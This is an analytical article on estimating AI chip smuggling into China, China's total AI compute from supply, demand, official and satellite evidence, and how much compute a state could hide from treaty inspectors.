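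Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI based its 25% detection rate on studies of other crimes, which estimated rates of about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also reveals their earlier shipments. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish whether the detection rate is 15% or 50%.

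| Detection rate | Total, H100e | Total without Megaspeed, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.53 million | 1.09 million |
| 25% | 612,000 | 434,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 | 181,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 | 136,000 |

The totals at 10% and 80% nearly match the ends of Epoch AI's interval for this route, so almost all of the interval's width comes from this one guessed percentage.

The study also gives two versions of that guess. Its main text gives a 90% range of 10 to 80% with a median of 25%, while a footnote gives 10 to 60% with a median of 24.5%. If the distribution is lognormal, a common choice for quantities that are occasionally very large, the median is the square root of the product of the range's two ends, which is 24.5% for the footnote's range and 28% for the main text's. The simulation therefore probably used the footnote's range, although the published interval is wide enough for either.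 The choice of range affects only the low end of the estimate.

Dividing all detected smuggling by one detection rate assumes that investigators miss large operations as often as small ones. At a 25% rate, 459,000 H100e would have gone undetected. Smuggling that much would take five or six more networks of the Supermicro case's discounted size, and networks that big are harder to hide than small ones. If investigators instead find half of what large networks move and a tenth of what small ones do, the two big cases imply 258,000 H100e and the ten small ones 240,000, or about 500,000 together. The total changes little, but nearly half of it would have arrived in small lots, probably for many buyers.

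Epoch AI calls it almost certain that the true total is above 300,000. That confidence relies on the evidence from resellers. The diversion evidence alone doesn't support it, since the low end of its interval is 180,000 and the discounted allegations add up to only 153,000.

### From resellers to a total

Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and reporters can find them. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25. A month later the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. Even the ordinary orders matter if the limit on training runs is low. If the chips were H100s, 300 of them at 50% utilisation would finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 77 days.

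The second estimate multiplies the number of such vendors by what each one sells:

smuggled chips = vendors × chips per vendor ÷ share of smuggled chips that vendors handle

For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It estimates that these vendors handle about 82% of smuggled chips (90% interval of 57 to 96%) and that end users arrange the rest themselves.

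If sales per vendor follow a lognormal distribution, the median vendor sells about 1,600 chips a year, but the mean is about 2,700 because a few vendors sell far more. With 75 vendors, the median gives about 143,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and the mean gives about 246,000. A simulation that draws one sales figure for the whole market each time will have a median near the lower total and a very wide interval. Drawing a separate figure for each vendor will give a result near the higher total, with an interval that is too narrow. Epoch AI compromised by assuming that vendors' sales are partly correlated.

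For 2025 it widened the range to 20 to 200 vendors, because reporters counted them less often that year. It also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July, when the United States banned Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier export rules. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips in those months, including almost $400 million through one company.

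This route gives a median of 700,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Why the combined figure is higher and more precise

Epoch AI's final estimate is a weighted average of the estimates from the two routes, with more weight on diversion. With that weighting, the average of the two medians would be below 615,000, but the published median is 660,000. The published interval is also narrower than either of the intervals that went into it.

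Both effects come from averaging the random draws instead of the final results. Suppose each route could give only 200,000, 500,000 or 1.6 million, with equal probability. The median of each is 500,000. If a computer draws one value from each and averages the pair, the median of the nine equally likely combinations is 900,000, because a high draw raises the average much more than a low draw lowers it. The chance of the highest result also falls from one in three to one in nine, because both draws have to be high at once. The chance of the lowest result falls in the same way, so the interval shrinks.

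The narrower range is justified if the two methods' errors are independent, but they are only partly so. Five cases appear in both lists of evidence, and the sales the *Financial Times* found may include some of the Supermicro servers. An analyst who thought one method was right, without knowing which, would pick one at random in each run. By a rough calculation with equal weights, that would give a 90% interval of about 190,000 to 2 million. This range is better for setting a limit that has to hold even if smuggling was at the high end.

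### Three estimates with shared inputs

Two earlier estimates gave similar results. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses a similar simulation for 2025 and counts smuggled chips as one part of a national total.

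| Estimate | 2024, H100e | 2025, H100e | Both years, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | taken from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The CNAS figure in H100e is Epoch AI's interpretation of the CNAS model, in which about a third of the chips are older A100s. ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips as one H100, which adds about 37,000 H100e to its total for the two years.

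Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled in 2025 is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's by count (280,000 against 216,000) but 54% higher by compute, because the two assume different mixes of chips. Epoch AI thinks about half were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100s, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. Epoch AI's mix is probably more accurate, since the Supermicro indictment and the *Financial Times* both describe Blackwells reaching China in large numbers.

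The three estimates share sources, so their agreement does not amount to three separate confirmations. CNAS supplied ChinaTalk's 2024 figure, as well as Epoch AI's 2024 vendor count and usual range of sales per vendor. Both later studies also rely on the Supermicro indictment and the same newspaper report, and the people who modelled the two earlier estimates commented on Epoch AI's draft. If CNAS was wrong about how much a typical vendor sells, Epoch AI's resale estimate and ChinaTalk's total are both wrong in the same direction.

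One case can also change the estimate a good deal. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e to 312,000 after the news about Supermicro. Most cases have far less effect. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case* reports that Taiwanese prosecutors have charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, over a network that allegedly smuggled 74 servers to China and tried to send 56 more. Nvidia says it found no sign that its employee knew of the scheme. At eight chips per server, the 74 servers would hold about 600 chips.

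CNAS collected some evidence that doesn't depend on a model. It found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, and the stock figures that some sellers gave implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers may advertise chips they don't have, and two dealers may advertise the same chips. The listings still suggest a market of at least tens of thousands of chips.

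### Procurement records, trade data and Nvidia's denials

Official documents record far smaller quantities. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. In South-East Asian trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments of restricted chips to Hong Kong and China, worth about $13.4 million. If those chips cost about $30,000 each, as the procurement records imply, the shipments would hold about 450 chips. Together, the two sets of records cover roughly a thousandth of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate.

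C4ADS thinks, with good reason, that its counts almost certainly understate the flow. The procurement search covers only public buyers over about six months, and C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents. The search would miss a private internet company that wanted 2,000 chips, because the company would not publish a tender for them.

Some of the 56 may not have been smuggled. The examples in C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* include four A100s that a state telecommunications institute bought under a 2025 contract. Chinese firms could import that model legally until October 2022, and ChinaTalk estimates that they bought nearly 200,000, so these four could have come from old stock. The records are good evidence that restricted chips are still being sold in China, but they don't reliably show how many cross the border.

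Nvidia, the company best placed to know, long denied that there was a problem. In May 2025 it said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions from members of Congress under oath on 1 December 2026. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that one of them, Gregory Meeks, said afterwards that Huang had acknowledged the diversion of some American AI chips to China, without saying that they were Nvidia's. Huang then told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. He said the diversion happened far down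 the supply chain and maintained that Megaspeed was not responsible.

Nvidia had a commercial interest in the earlier denials, because evidence of smuggling strengthens the case for tighter rules on its sales. The later admission confirms that smuggling happens, but not how much. If Huang is right about Megaspeed, the hand calculation falls from 612,000 to 434,000 H100e.

Later court cases may provide more evidence. The US justice and commerce departments say they have charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. If three quarters of the smuggling in 2024 and 2025 went undetected, some of it should surface in later cases. A few years without new large cases from that period would suggest that the detection rate was higher than 25% and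 the total smuggled was lower.

### Legal imports before 2026

Legal imports are much easier to count than smuggled chips, because the sellers are publicly traded companies and Nvidia made special chips for China. ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's sales data to estimate how many of each chip model Chinese customers bought.

| Chip | Legal to sell to China until | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
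| Nvidia A800 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | varies | 35,500 | 22,000 |
| Total | | 1.97 million | 463,000 |

The 90% interval is 395,000 to 570,000 H100e. Its upper end is 1.4 times its lower end, compared with 5.5 times for Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling. Most of the uncertainty comes from the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide before the controls, so analysts have to guess China's share.

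The H20 makes up three quarters of the chips but less than half of the compute, because each has only about 15% of an H100's speed. ChinaTalk describes it as arguably better than an H100 for inference (running trained models) because its memory is fast. China therefore gained more inference capacity from these purchases than the compute total suggests.

According to ChinaTalk's figures, smugglers brought in about as much compute as legal importers did. This is plausible because the best chips were legal only in the early years, when fewer firms wanted them, and smugglers have mostly brought in newer, faster models.

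### The H200 forecast and what arrived

Legal imports seemed likely to grow in 2026, after the US government agreed to license sales of the H200. Early that year, Erich Grunewald, one of the two modellers behind the CNAS estimate, forecast that legally imported H200s would make up about 60% of the compute China acquired in 2026. He expected Huawei chips made in China to supply about 25%, and the rest to come from smuggled chips and Huawei chips that foreign factories had made illegally.

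Grunewald's total was 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. If a B300 counts as 2.5 H100e, the rate ChinaTalk gives for the similar B200, he expected about 800,000 H100e, including 480,000 H200s. (An H200 counts as one H100e.)

Far fewer H200s seem to have entered mainland China. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, reported the first shipments at the end of August. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them. At about $25,000 per chip, the price in two of Epoch AI's smuggling cases, that would be about 96,000 chips. The revenue may include other models, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

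CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from November, says that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. The US government had approved ten buyers. Even if all ten received that many, the total would be roughly 100,000, about a fifth of what Grunewald expected. Small quantities also arrived through intermediaries.

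However, Reuters' sources said that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An earlier report in *The Information* said that total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, because officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference. Grunewald's forecast was thus reasonable about Nvidia's supply but wrong about how many chips Beijing would let in. There had been a warning when Washington lifted its ban on the H20 in July 2025 and Beijing responded by restricting imports of it.

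The reported stock of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with other figures. IFP estimated that Nvidia had made 250,000 H200s for China by the time it reportedly moved production capacity to newer chips, so Nvidia would have had to make many more afterwards. At $25,000 each, the chips would be worth $15 billion, six times the sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia may still own most of them, or other firms may have bought them through sales that Nvidia recorded elsewhere. The two anonymous sources may also be wrong about the number.

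If the number is right, the stock is nearly as large as Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. It is already on Chinese territory, so Beijing could let the chips through in far less time than it would take to build a factory. Estimates of what China could field in a crisis should therefore include it, but estimates of what Chinese developers could use in late 2026 should not.

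Grunewald's forecast also looks too low for Huawei. It gives Huawei a quarter of the total, or about 200,000 H100e, but Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei would produce 880,000 in 2026. Some of those chips won't reach customers until 2027, and there are doubts about their memory. But if both figures are roughly right, licensed H200s supplied closer to 10% of China's new compute than to 60%.

Prices suggest that the supply of chips from all routes has not kept up with demand. CNAS cites a *Financial Times* report from September 2024 that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. By the end of October 2026, according to CNA, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with the banned Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Higher prices also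 make smuggling more profitable, so it may not have fallen in 2026 even though investigators had broken up some large networks.

Chinese companies have turned to a weaker product that American rules allow. Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. If each card were only as fast as an H20, the order would add 450,000 H100e, about as much as all legal imports before 2026. These are orders, though, and Beijing could hold up the cards as it did the H200s.

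## How national totals are checked against each other

An analyst estimates a national total by adding up the chips that a country has made, bought, smuggled and rented. Outsiders cannot inspect most of China's chips, so the best check on such a total is to estimate it again from different evidence. ChinaTalk did this in two articles published on consecutive days in April 2026. One counts chips, and the other works backwards from the computing power that Chinese AI services and training runs need. The two analysts did not compare numbers until both had finished, and both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e.

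### Counting the chips

The supply-side article from ChinaTalk adds four channels, mostly up to the end of 2025.

| Channel | Median, H100e | 90% interval, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
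| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Huawei supplies just over three quarters of the compute from Chinese companies. Nine smaller firms supply the rest, led by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head with about 70,000 H100e. For rented chips, the analyst gave each known overseas project a range of possible sizes, then multiplied the result to allow for unreported rentals. The most important project is a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia.

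The published range for the total is wider than it needs to be. It runs from the sum of the four channels' low ends, 1.75 million H100e, to the sum of their high ends, 4.8 million, as if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction at once. If the errors were independent, the 90% interval would be roughly 2.2 to 4 million. Some errors may even offset each other, because a company that can rent Blackwells in Malaysia has less reason to smuggle them.

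Other published shares differ from this total partly because they count different chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says Chinese customers owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e is 14% of the 20 million it uses as the world total. Epoch AI's 5% leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from smaller Chinese chipmakers. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips add about three percentage points, which brings its share to about 8%. Without rented chips, ChinaTalk's total is 1.8 million H100e, or 9%, so the two sources nearly agree. This is expected, because ChinaTalk took its Nvidia and Huawei figures from Epoch AI.

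About 4.8 million chips make up those 1.8 million H100e, so the average AI chip in China has 38% of an H100's peak speed. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* shows why that matters by comparing two imaginary countries that each have 2 million H100e. The first has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the best, and the second has 7 million, nearly all weak. The second country would certainly get less from the same total. The article goes further and argues that only the first could train frontier models, because weak chips spend more of their time exchanging data with each other. That is too absolute, given that Huawei has trained a large model on 6,000 of its own chips.

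### Working backwards from use

The demand-side article from ChinaTalk starts from work instead of hardware, and estimates that running China's AI services keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. The largest item, at 50,000 H100e, is businesses that connect their own software to a model. To get that figure, the analyst used OpenAI's disclosures of roughly how many large customers it has and how many tokens they use, and assumed that Chinese business demand is 40% of the American total. Recommendation systems in shopping and video apps add 30,000. Surveillance, military and industrial uses add 45,000, the item in which he has least confidence.

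For training, he took the 2.79 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and raised the figure by half, because he suspects Chinese labs of understating their use. He then estimated how many training runs of various sizes about 20 Chinese organisations carry out, and added experiments, video and image models, and self-driving simulations. The total is 298 million H100e-hours a year, or about 70 runs of V3's adjusted size. If training clusters run for four months a year and are 80% busy during that time, this work requires 128,000 H100e.

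Two more assumptions turn the workload into a national stock:

installed chips = 237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 128,000 ≈ 558,000 H100e

national stock = 558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The 55% allows for low demand at night and spare capacity among chips that serve users. The 20% allows for chips in transit, in unfinished clusters or in reserve. Both percentages describe how many chips are working, not utilisation in the sense of speed achieved during a training run. They come from conversations and rules of thumb.

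| Assumption changed | National stock, H100e |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8 million |
| 10% or 30% instead of 20% | 5.6 million or 1.9 million |
| 40% or 70% instead of 55% | 3.6 million or 2.3 million |
| Both at their low ends, or both at their high ends | 7.2 million or 1.6 million |
| Training clusters 60% busy instead of 80% | 3.0 million |

The published range of 1.9 to 5.6 million comes from varying only the 20% figure, so it understates the uncertainty even if we accept the estimates of surveillance and business use.

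The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice. The article defines the 20% as the share of all chips ever bought that are busy at a given moment. By its own figures, 237,000 H100e are busy with inference and an average of 34,000 with training. Dividing the sum, 271,000, by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half the published total. The article instead divides 558,000 by 20%, but that figure already includes idle inference chips and training clusters between runs. A total of 2.8 million would mean that fewer than 10% of the chips are busy at any moment.

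An official statistic suggests that the workload estimate is itself too low. TechNode's *China authority says daily AI token usage exceeds 140 trillion in March* (2026) attributes that figure to a senior statistics official at a government briefing. The demand-side article assumes that one H100e processes 0.8 million tokens an hour when serving businesses. A ChinaTalk reader calculated that, at that rate, 140 trillion tokens a day would require 7.3 million H100e, far more than anyone thinks China has. Small models and tokens that a model only reads need much less computing, so the true rate must be higher. But even at ten times the assumed rate, processing the official count would require 730,000 H100e, three times the article's figure for all inference.

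### What a gap would mean

If the chip count is higher than the demand estimate, some chips may be idle, the analyst may have missed some uses, or some of the counted chips may not exist. If demand is higher, Chinese firms are probably renting or smuggling more chips than the count includes, or the demand estimate is too high. When idle time is counted only once, the estimates in ChinaTalk's two articles differ, at about 2.8 million and 1.4 million.

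There is some evidence of idle chips. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), from the Chinese state research academy CAICT, says that use of AI computing centres varies widely and singles out those built by local governments and state-owned investors. But these centres are probably a small part of the total. ChinaTalk's *China’s weird chip surplus explained* cites figures from the magazine Caijing showing that local governments and state firms invested at least 27.5 billion yuan in AI computing in the first ten months of 2024. Big technology companies and state telecom operators planned to spend about 215 billion yuan that year, though the technology companies' figure covers all their capital spending.

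Delays in installing chips also explain part of the gap. If China's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, like the world's, 37% of it would have been bought in the latest six months, well short of the 80% that the demand-side article treats as out of service.

Meanwhile, Chinese developers complain of having too few chips. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports that shortages are holding back Chinese AI, and the tripling of server prices in 2026 supports this. Idle centres and shortages can coexist because small, scattered centres are little help to a leading lab. CAICT says that training a large model from scratch takes a high-end cluster of about 10,000 chips.

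Missed workloads are the more likely explanation for most of the gap. If Chinese firms rent 1.03 million H100e abroad and keep 55% of them busy, those chips alone do twice as much work as the demand-side article estimates for the whole country. Some of the rented capacity may not be running yet, but the token count also suggests that workloads were missed. The two totals probably match because the demand estimate includes too little work and too many idle chips, and these errors happen to cancel out.

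### The official figure of 1,882 exaFLOP/s

The Chinese government publishes its own total. On 21 April 2026 Zhang Yunming, a vice-minister of industry and information technology, said that China's "intelligent computing power", meaning compute for AI, had reached 1,882 exaFLOP/s by the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). One exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸ operations a second, the peak speed of 1,000 H100s on 16-bit numbers or 500 on 8-bit numbers. The conversion therefore depends on the precision:

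16-bit: 1,882 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 1.88 million H100e

8-bit: 1,882 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁵) = 0.94 million H100e

Zhang's reported statement doesn't specify the numerical precision, but other releases suggest it is 16-bit. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an official figure of 788 exaFLOP/s for June 2025 and labels it as 16-bit. Kurs' *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI* gives 2,185 exaFLOP/s for June 2026, up 177% in a year, which implies 789 a year earlier. This nearly matches the 16-bit figure, so the later figures appear to belong to the same series.

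| Date | Official figure, exaFLOP/s | H100e if 16-bit | H100e if 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.79 million | 0.39 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.59 million | 0.80 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.88 million | 0.94 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.19 million | 1.09 million |

The December figure, from CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), has nearly the same date as ChinaTalk's chip count. At 16-bit precision, it is 13% below the 1.82 million H100e that ChinaTalk counts inside China, which is good agreement for two such different sources.

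The official total and ChinaTalk's may not cover the same machines. The official total could include graphics cards and AI chips older than the A100, which ChinaTalk leaves out. It could also include some general-purpose machines. An earlier Chinese index, translated in CSET's *White Paper on China’s Computing Power Development Index* (2021), included ordinary servers but not PCs or phones, and put all of China's computing power at 135 exaFLOP/s. The official total may also miss smuggled chips, because their owners may not report them. ChinaTalk's total for China is 1.37 million H100e without smuggled chips and 1.82 million with them. The official figure lies between the two, so it can't be used to determine how much smuggling there was.

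The growth in the official series is harder to explain. The series doubled in the second half of 2025, adding about 800,000 H100e. Huawei shipped about 570,000 H100e in the whole year, and Epoch AI's median estimate of that year's smuggling is 480,000, so half a year of both would supply only about 525,000. Tao notes that the research firm IDC had forecast 1,037 exaFLOP/s for the end of the year. Data centres may have been switching on chips they had bought earlier, or the government may have started counting more of them.

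*China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), a *South China Morning Post* report carried by The Star, compares China's official figure of 1,882 exaFLOP/s with the country's entries in the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. A ratio of 6,000 implies that those entries totalled about 0.3 exaFLOP/s. The report warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. The Top500 measures how fast single machines do 64-bit arithmetic, which AI chips are much slower at, and the official figure would fall to 120 to 230 exaFLOP/s on that standard. That is still 400 to 700 times the Top500 total, mostly because the list was not designed to count AI chips and China had stopped submitting its best machines.

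Two months later, one new Top500 entry, China's LineShine, undermined the comparison. Jon Peddie Research's *China’s LineShine tops the Top500 and it did it without GPUs* gives the machine's power draw as roughly 42 megawatts and its efficiency as about 52 billion operations per second per watt. Multiplying the two gives about 2.2 exaFLOP/s, seven times the total for all of China's earlier entries. The ratio therefore fell from 6,000 to below 1,000, even though LineShine's AI performance is comparatively ordinary and it added very little to China's AI compute.

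### Power, cooling and satellite images

Analysts can also estimate compute from electricity, because every chip needs power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts OpenAI's disclosed 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 into about 1.7 million H100e, nearly as much as ChinaTalk finds in all of China. That is about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e, down from 1.9 two years earlier, because newer chips do more work per watt. Huawei's CloudMatrix needs about 2 kilowatts per H100e even before cooling. A 100-megawatt site could therefore hold 90,000 H100e of recent Nvidia hardware or 50,000 of Huawei's, so a power estimate is of limited use unless the analyst knows whose chips the site uses.

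The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests what images add at two known sites. One is a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, which the developer Khazna announced in October 2024 and said would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. Satellite images confirmed that work had begun. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". By August Khazna had also moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, which the study describes as much more realistic. An analyst who relied on the first announcement would have been more than a year early in counting up to 90,000 H100e.

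At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the analyst could compare images with utility records and permits. The local utility had labelled one substation as 150 megawatts on a satellite photo. A third substation looked about the same size, so the study inferred another 150 megawatts. The utility's later statements supported this. Aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI had been offered permits for 15. By October, a satellite image showed 12 turbines. An estimate based on the grid connection alone would have missed the turbines' power.

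Cooling equipment gave a rougher estimate. Epoch AI's method of counting chillers and cooling towers puts Colossus at 200 to 500 megawatts, a range that includes the published figure of 300. At the site's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, that range implies 130,000 to 330,000 chips, compared with the actual count of about 200,000. The estimate is rough partly because an observer can count the fans but can't see how fast they turn. Some Amazon data centres show no clear cooling equipment.

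Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number and type of chips, and the Federation of American Scientists concedes much of this. Images work best for following construction at large sites whose location is already known. Those taken before the roof goes on may show how many rows of racks the owner plans. Once a site is finished, little changes from above, though newer thermal satellites may be able to detect its heat. For a national total, images are therefore more useful for correcting the dates and sizes of announced projects than for providing a count.

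### Double counting, retired chips and rented chips

An analyst who adds up several channels has to count each chip in only one. ChinaTalk counts Huawei's Ascends with TSMC dies as domestic, so adding those dies to the smuggling total would count them twice. Double counting can also happen with cloud companies such as Megaspeed. If an analyst estimated Megaspeed's rentable capacity from its imports and also counted its missing chips as smuggled, up to 111,000 H100e would be counted twice.

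Retired chips affect the totals less for now. ChinaTalk deducts nothing for chips that have burnt out. Epoch AI estimates that a chip typically lasts three to six years, and it starts its Nvidia count in 2022, which it expects to cover nearly all the chips still working. China's A100s, the oldest large group in ChinaTalk's count, come to 62,000 H100e, so removing them all would lower the total inside China by 3%.

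Retirement would matter much more if growth stopped. If sales were flat for eight years and chips lasted four, half the chips sold in that period would be retired by the end of it. Chips also leave frontier work before they fail. Epoch AI finds that recent designs were last used to train a frontier model a median of 3.9 years after release. An adversary short of chips could keep using them for longer, so an estimate of its capacity should still count chips past that age.

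Chips owned in one country and rented by a user in another can be counted twice. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200s (37,500 H100e) through a Japanese cloud company. These chips belong in Japan's total if the analyst counts by location and in China's if the analyst counts by user. Counting Japan's chips by location and China's by user would include them in both totals, and the world's national shares would add up to more than 100%.

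Chinese firms can probably use rented chips abroad for large-scale training, though ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending data over long distances. The chips in a training run mainly need fast links to each other, and Alibaba and ByteDance already train abroad.

The amount that Chinese firms rent is still the least certain part of the national total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100e and describes the true figure as probably near the lower one. Using 670,000 would reduce ChinaTalk's total from 2.8 million to 2.5 million. Cloud companies could narrow the range, but when ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, none would say.

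## How much computing power could stay hidden

Treaty inspectors need to estimate how much computing power a country could hide, rather than its national total. If China declared every chip in ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e and let inspectors monitor them all, none of that hardware would help it cheat, and inspectors would only have to worry about chips missing from the declaration. Nobody can count hidden chips directly, but analysts can put rough bounds on their number by working out how many chips have no known owner and how large a secret site could grow before someone noticed it.

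### Chips produced minus chips traced

The first bound is a residual, meaning whatever remains after subtracting the known from the total:

untraced compute = compute produced − compute traced to an owner

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory apply this to the whole world, using figures from Epoch AI. The world had produced 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million went to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving "on the order of a million". They treat that million as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster, but the figure is their assumption, and nobody has done the tracing.

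The figures are described as chips but are almost certainly in H100e. ChinaTalk's world total is 20 million H100e, and China had legally imported nearly two million individual chips from Nvidia and AMD alone, far more than 1.12 million.

Subtracting one large estimate from another makes the result sensitive to small errors in either. If true production were 5% higher than 20.2 million, the residual would double from one million to about two million. A treaty would help, because Nvidia and TSMC could hand over their production records. Huawei's output is harder for outsiders to establish, and a 20% error in Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 would amount to 176,000 H100e.

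A chip's location may also be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI's public catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the 20.2 million, or about 3 million. Megaspeed was a known buyer, yet about 50,000 of its chips were missing from Nvidia's count. A chip that disappears after a recorded sale may still count as traced, so the hidden amount could be larger than the residual. Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China, which indicates how large the difference could be.

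The residual could also be far too high as an upper bound on any one project's chips. It includes burnt-out chips and chips held by universities and small cloud companies, so a cheating state would hold only some of it.

### How small a site can escape notice

Chips that do useful work need power and cooling, which an outsider may be able to see. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of four sizes. The table adds the time each would need to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP at 50% utilisation.

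| Size, H100e | Power | Usual cooling | Run of 10²⁴ FLOP | Detection if nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plants | 5.6 hours | Likely |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plants | 2.3 days | Mostly likely, chiefly by satellite |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 23 days | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 231 days | No distinctive outward sign |

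Cooling explains the change at around 10 MW. Cooling towers are economic only above 5 to 10 MW, and they usually stand beside very large buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 10,000 H100e needs only about 2,000 square metres, so a row of towers next to it looks odd. Smaller sites use the same cooling equipment as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

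The evidence for the 10 MW threshold is thin. It comes from a classifier built by Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single piece of open research, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

A state trying to hide a site would do better than the table suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e, although they think the larger one would be hard to conceal. They call this part of their analysis very uncertain.

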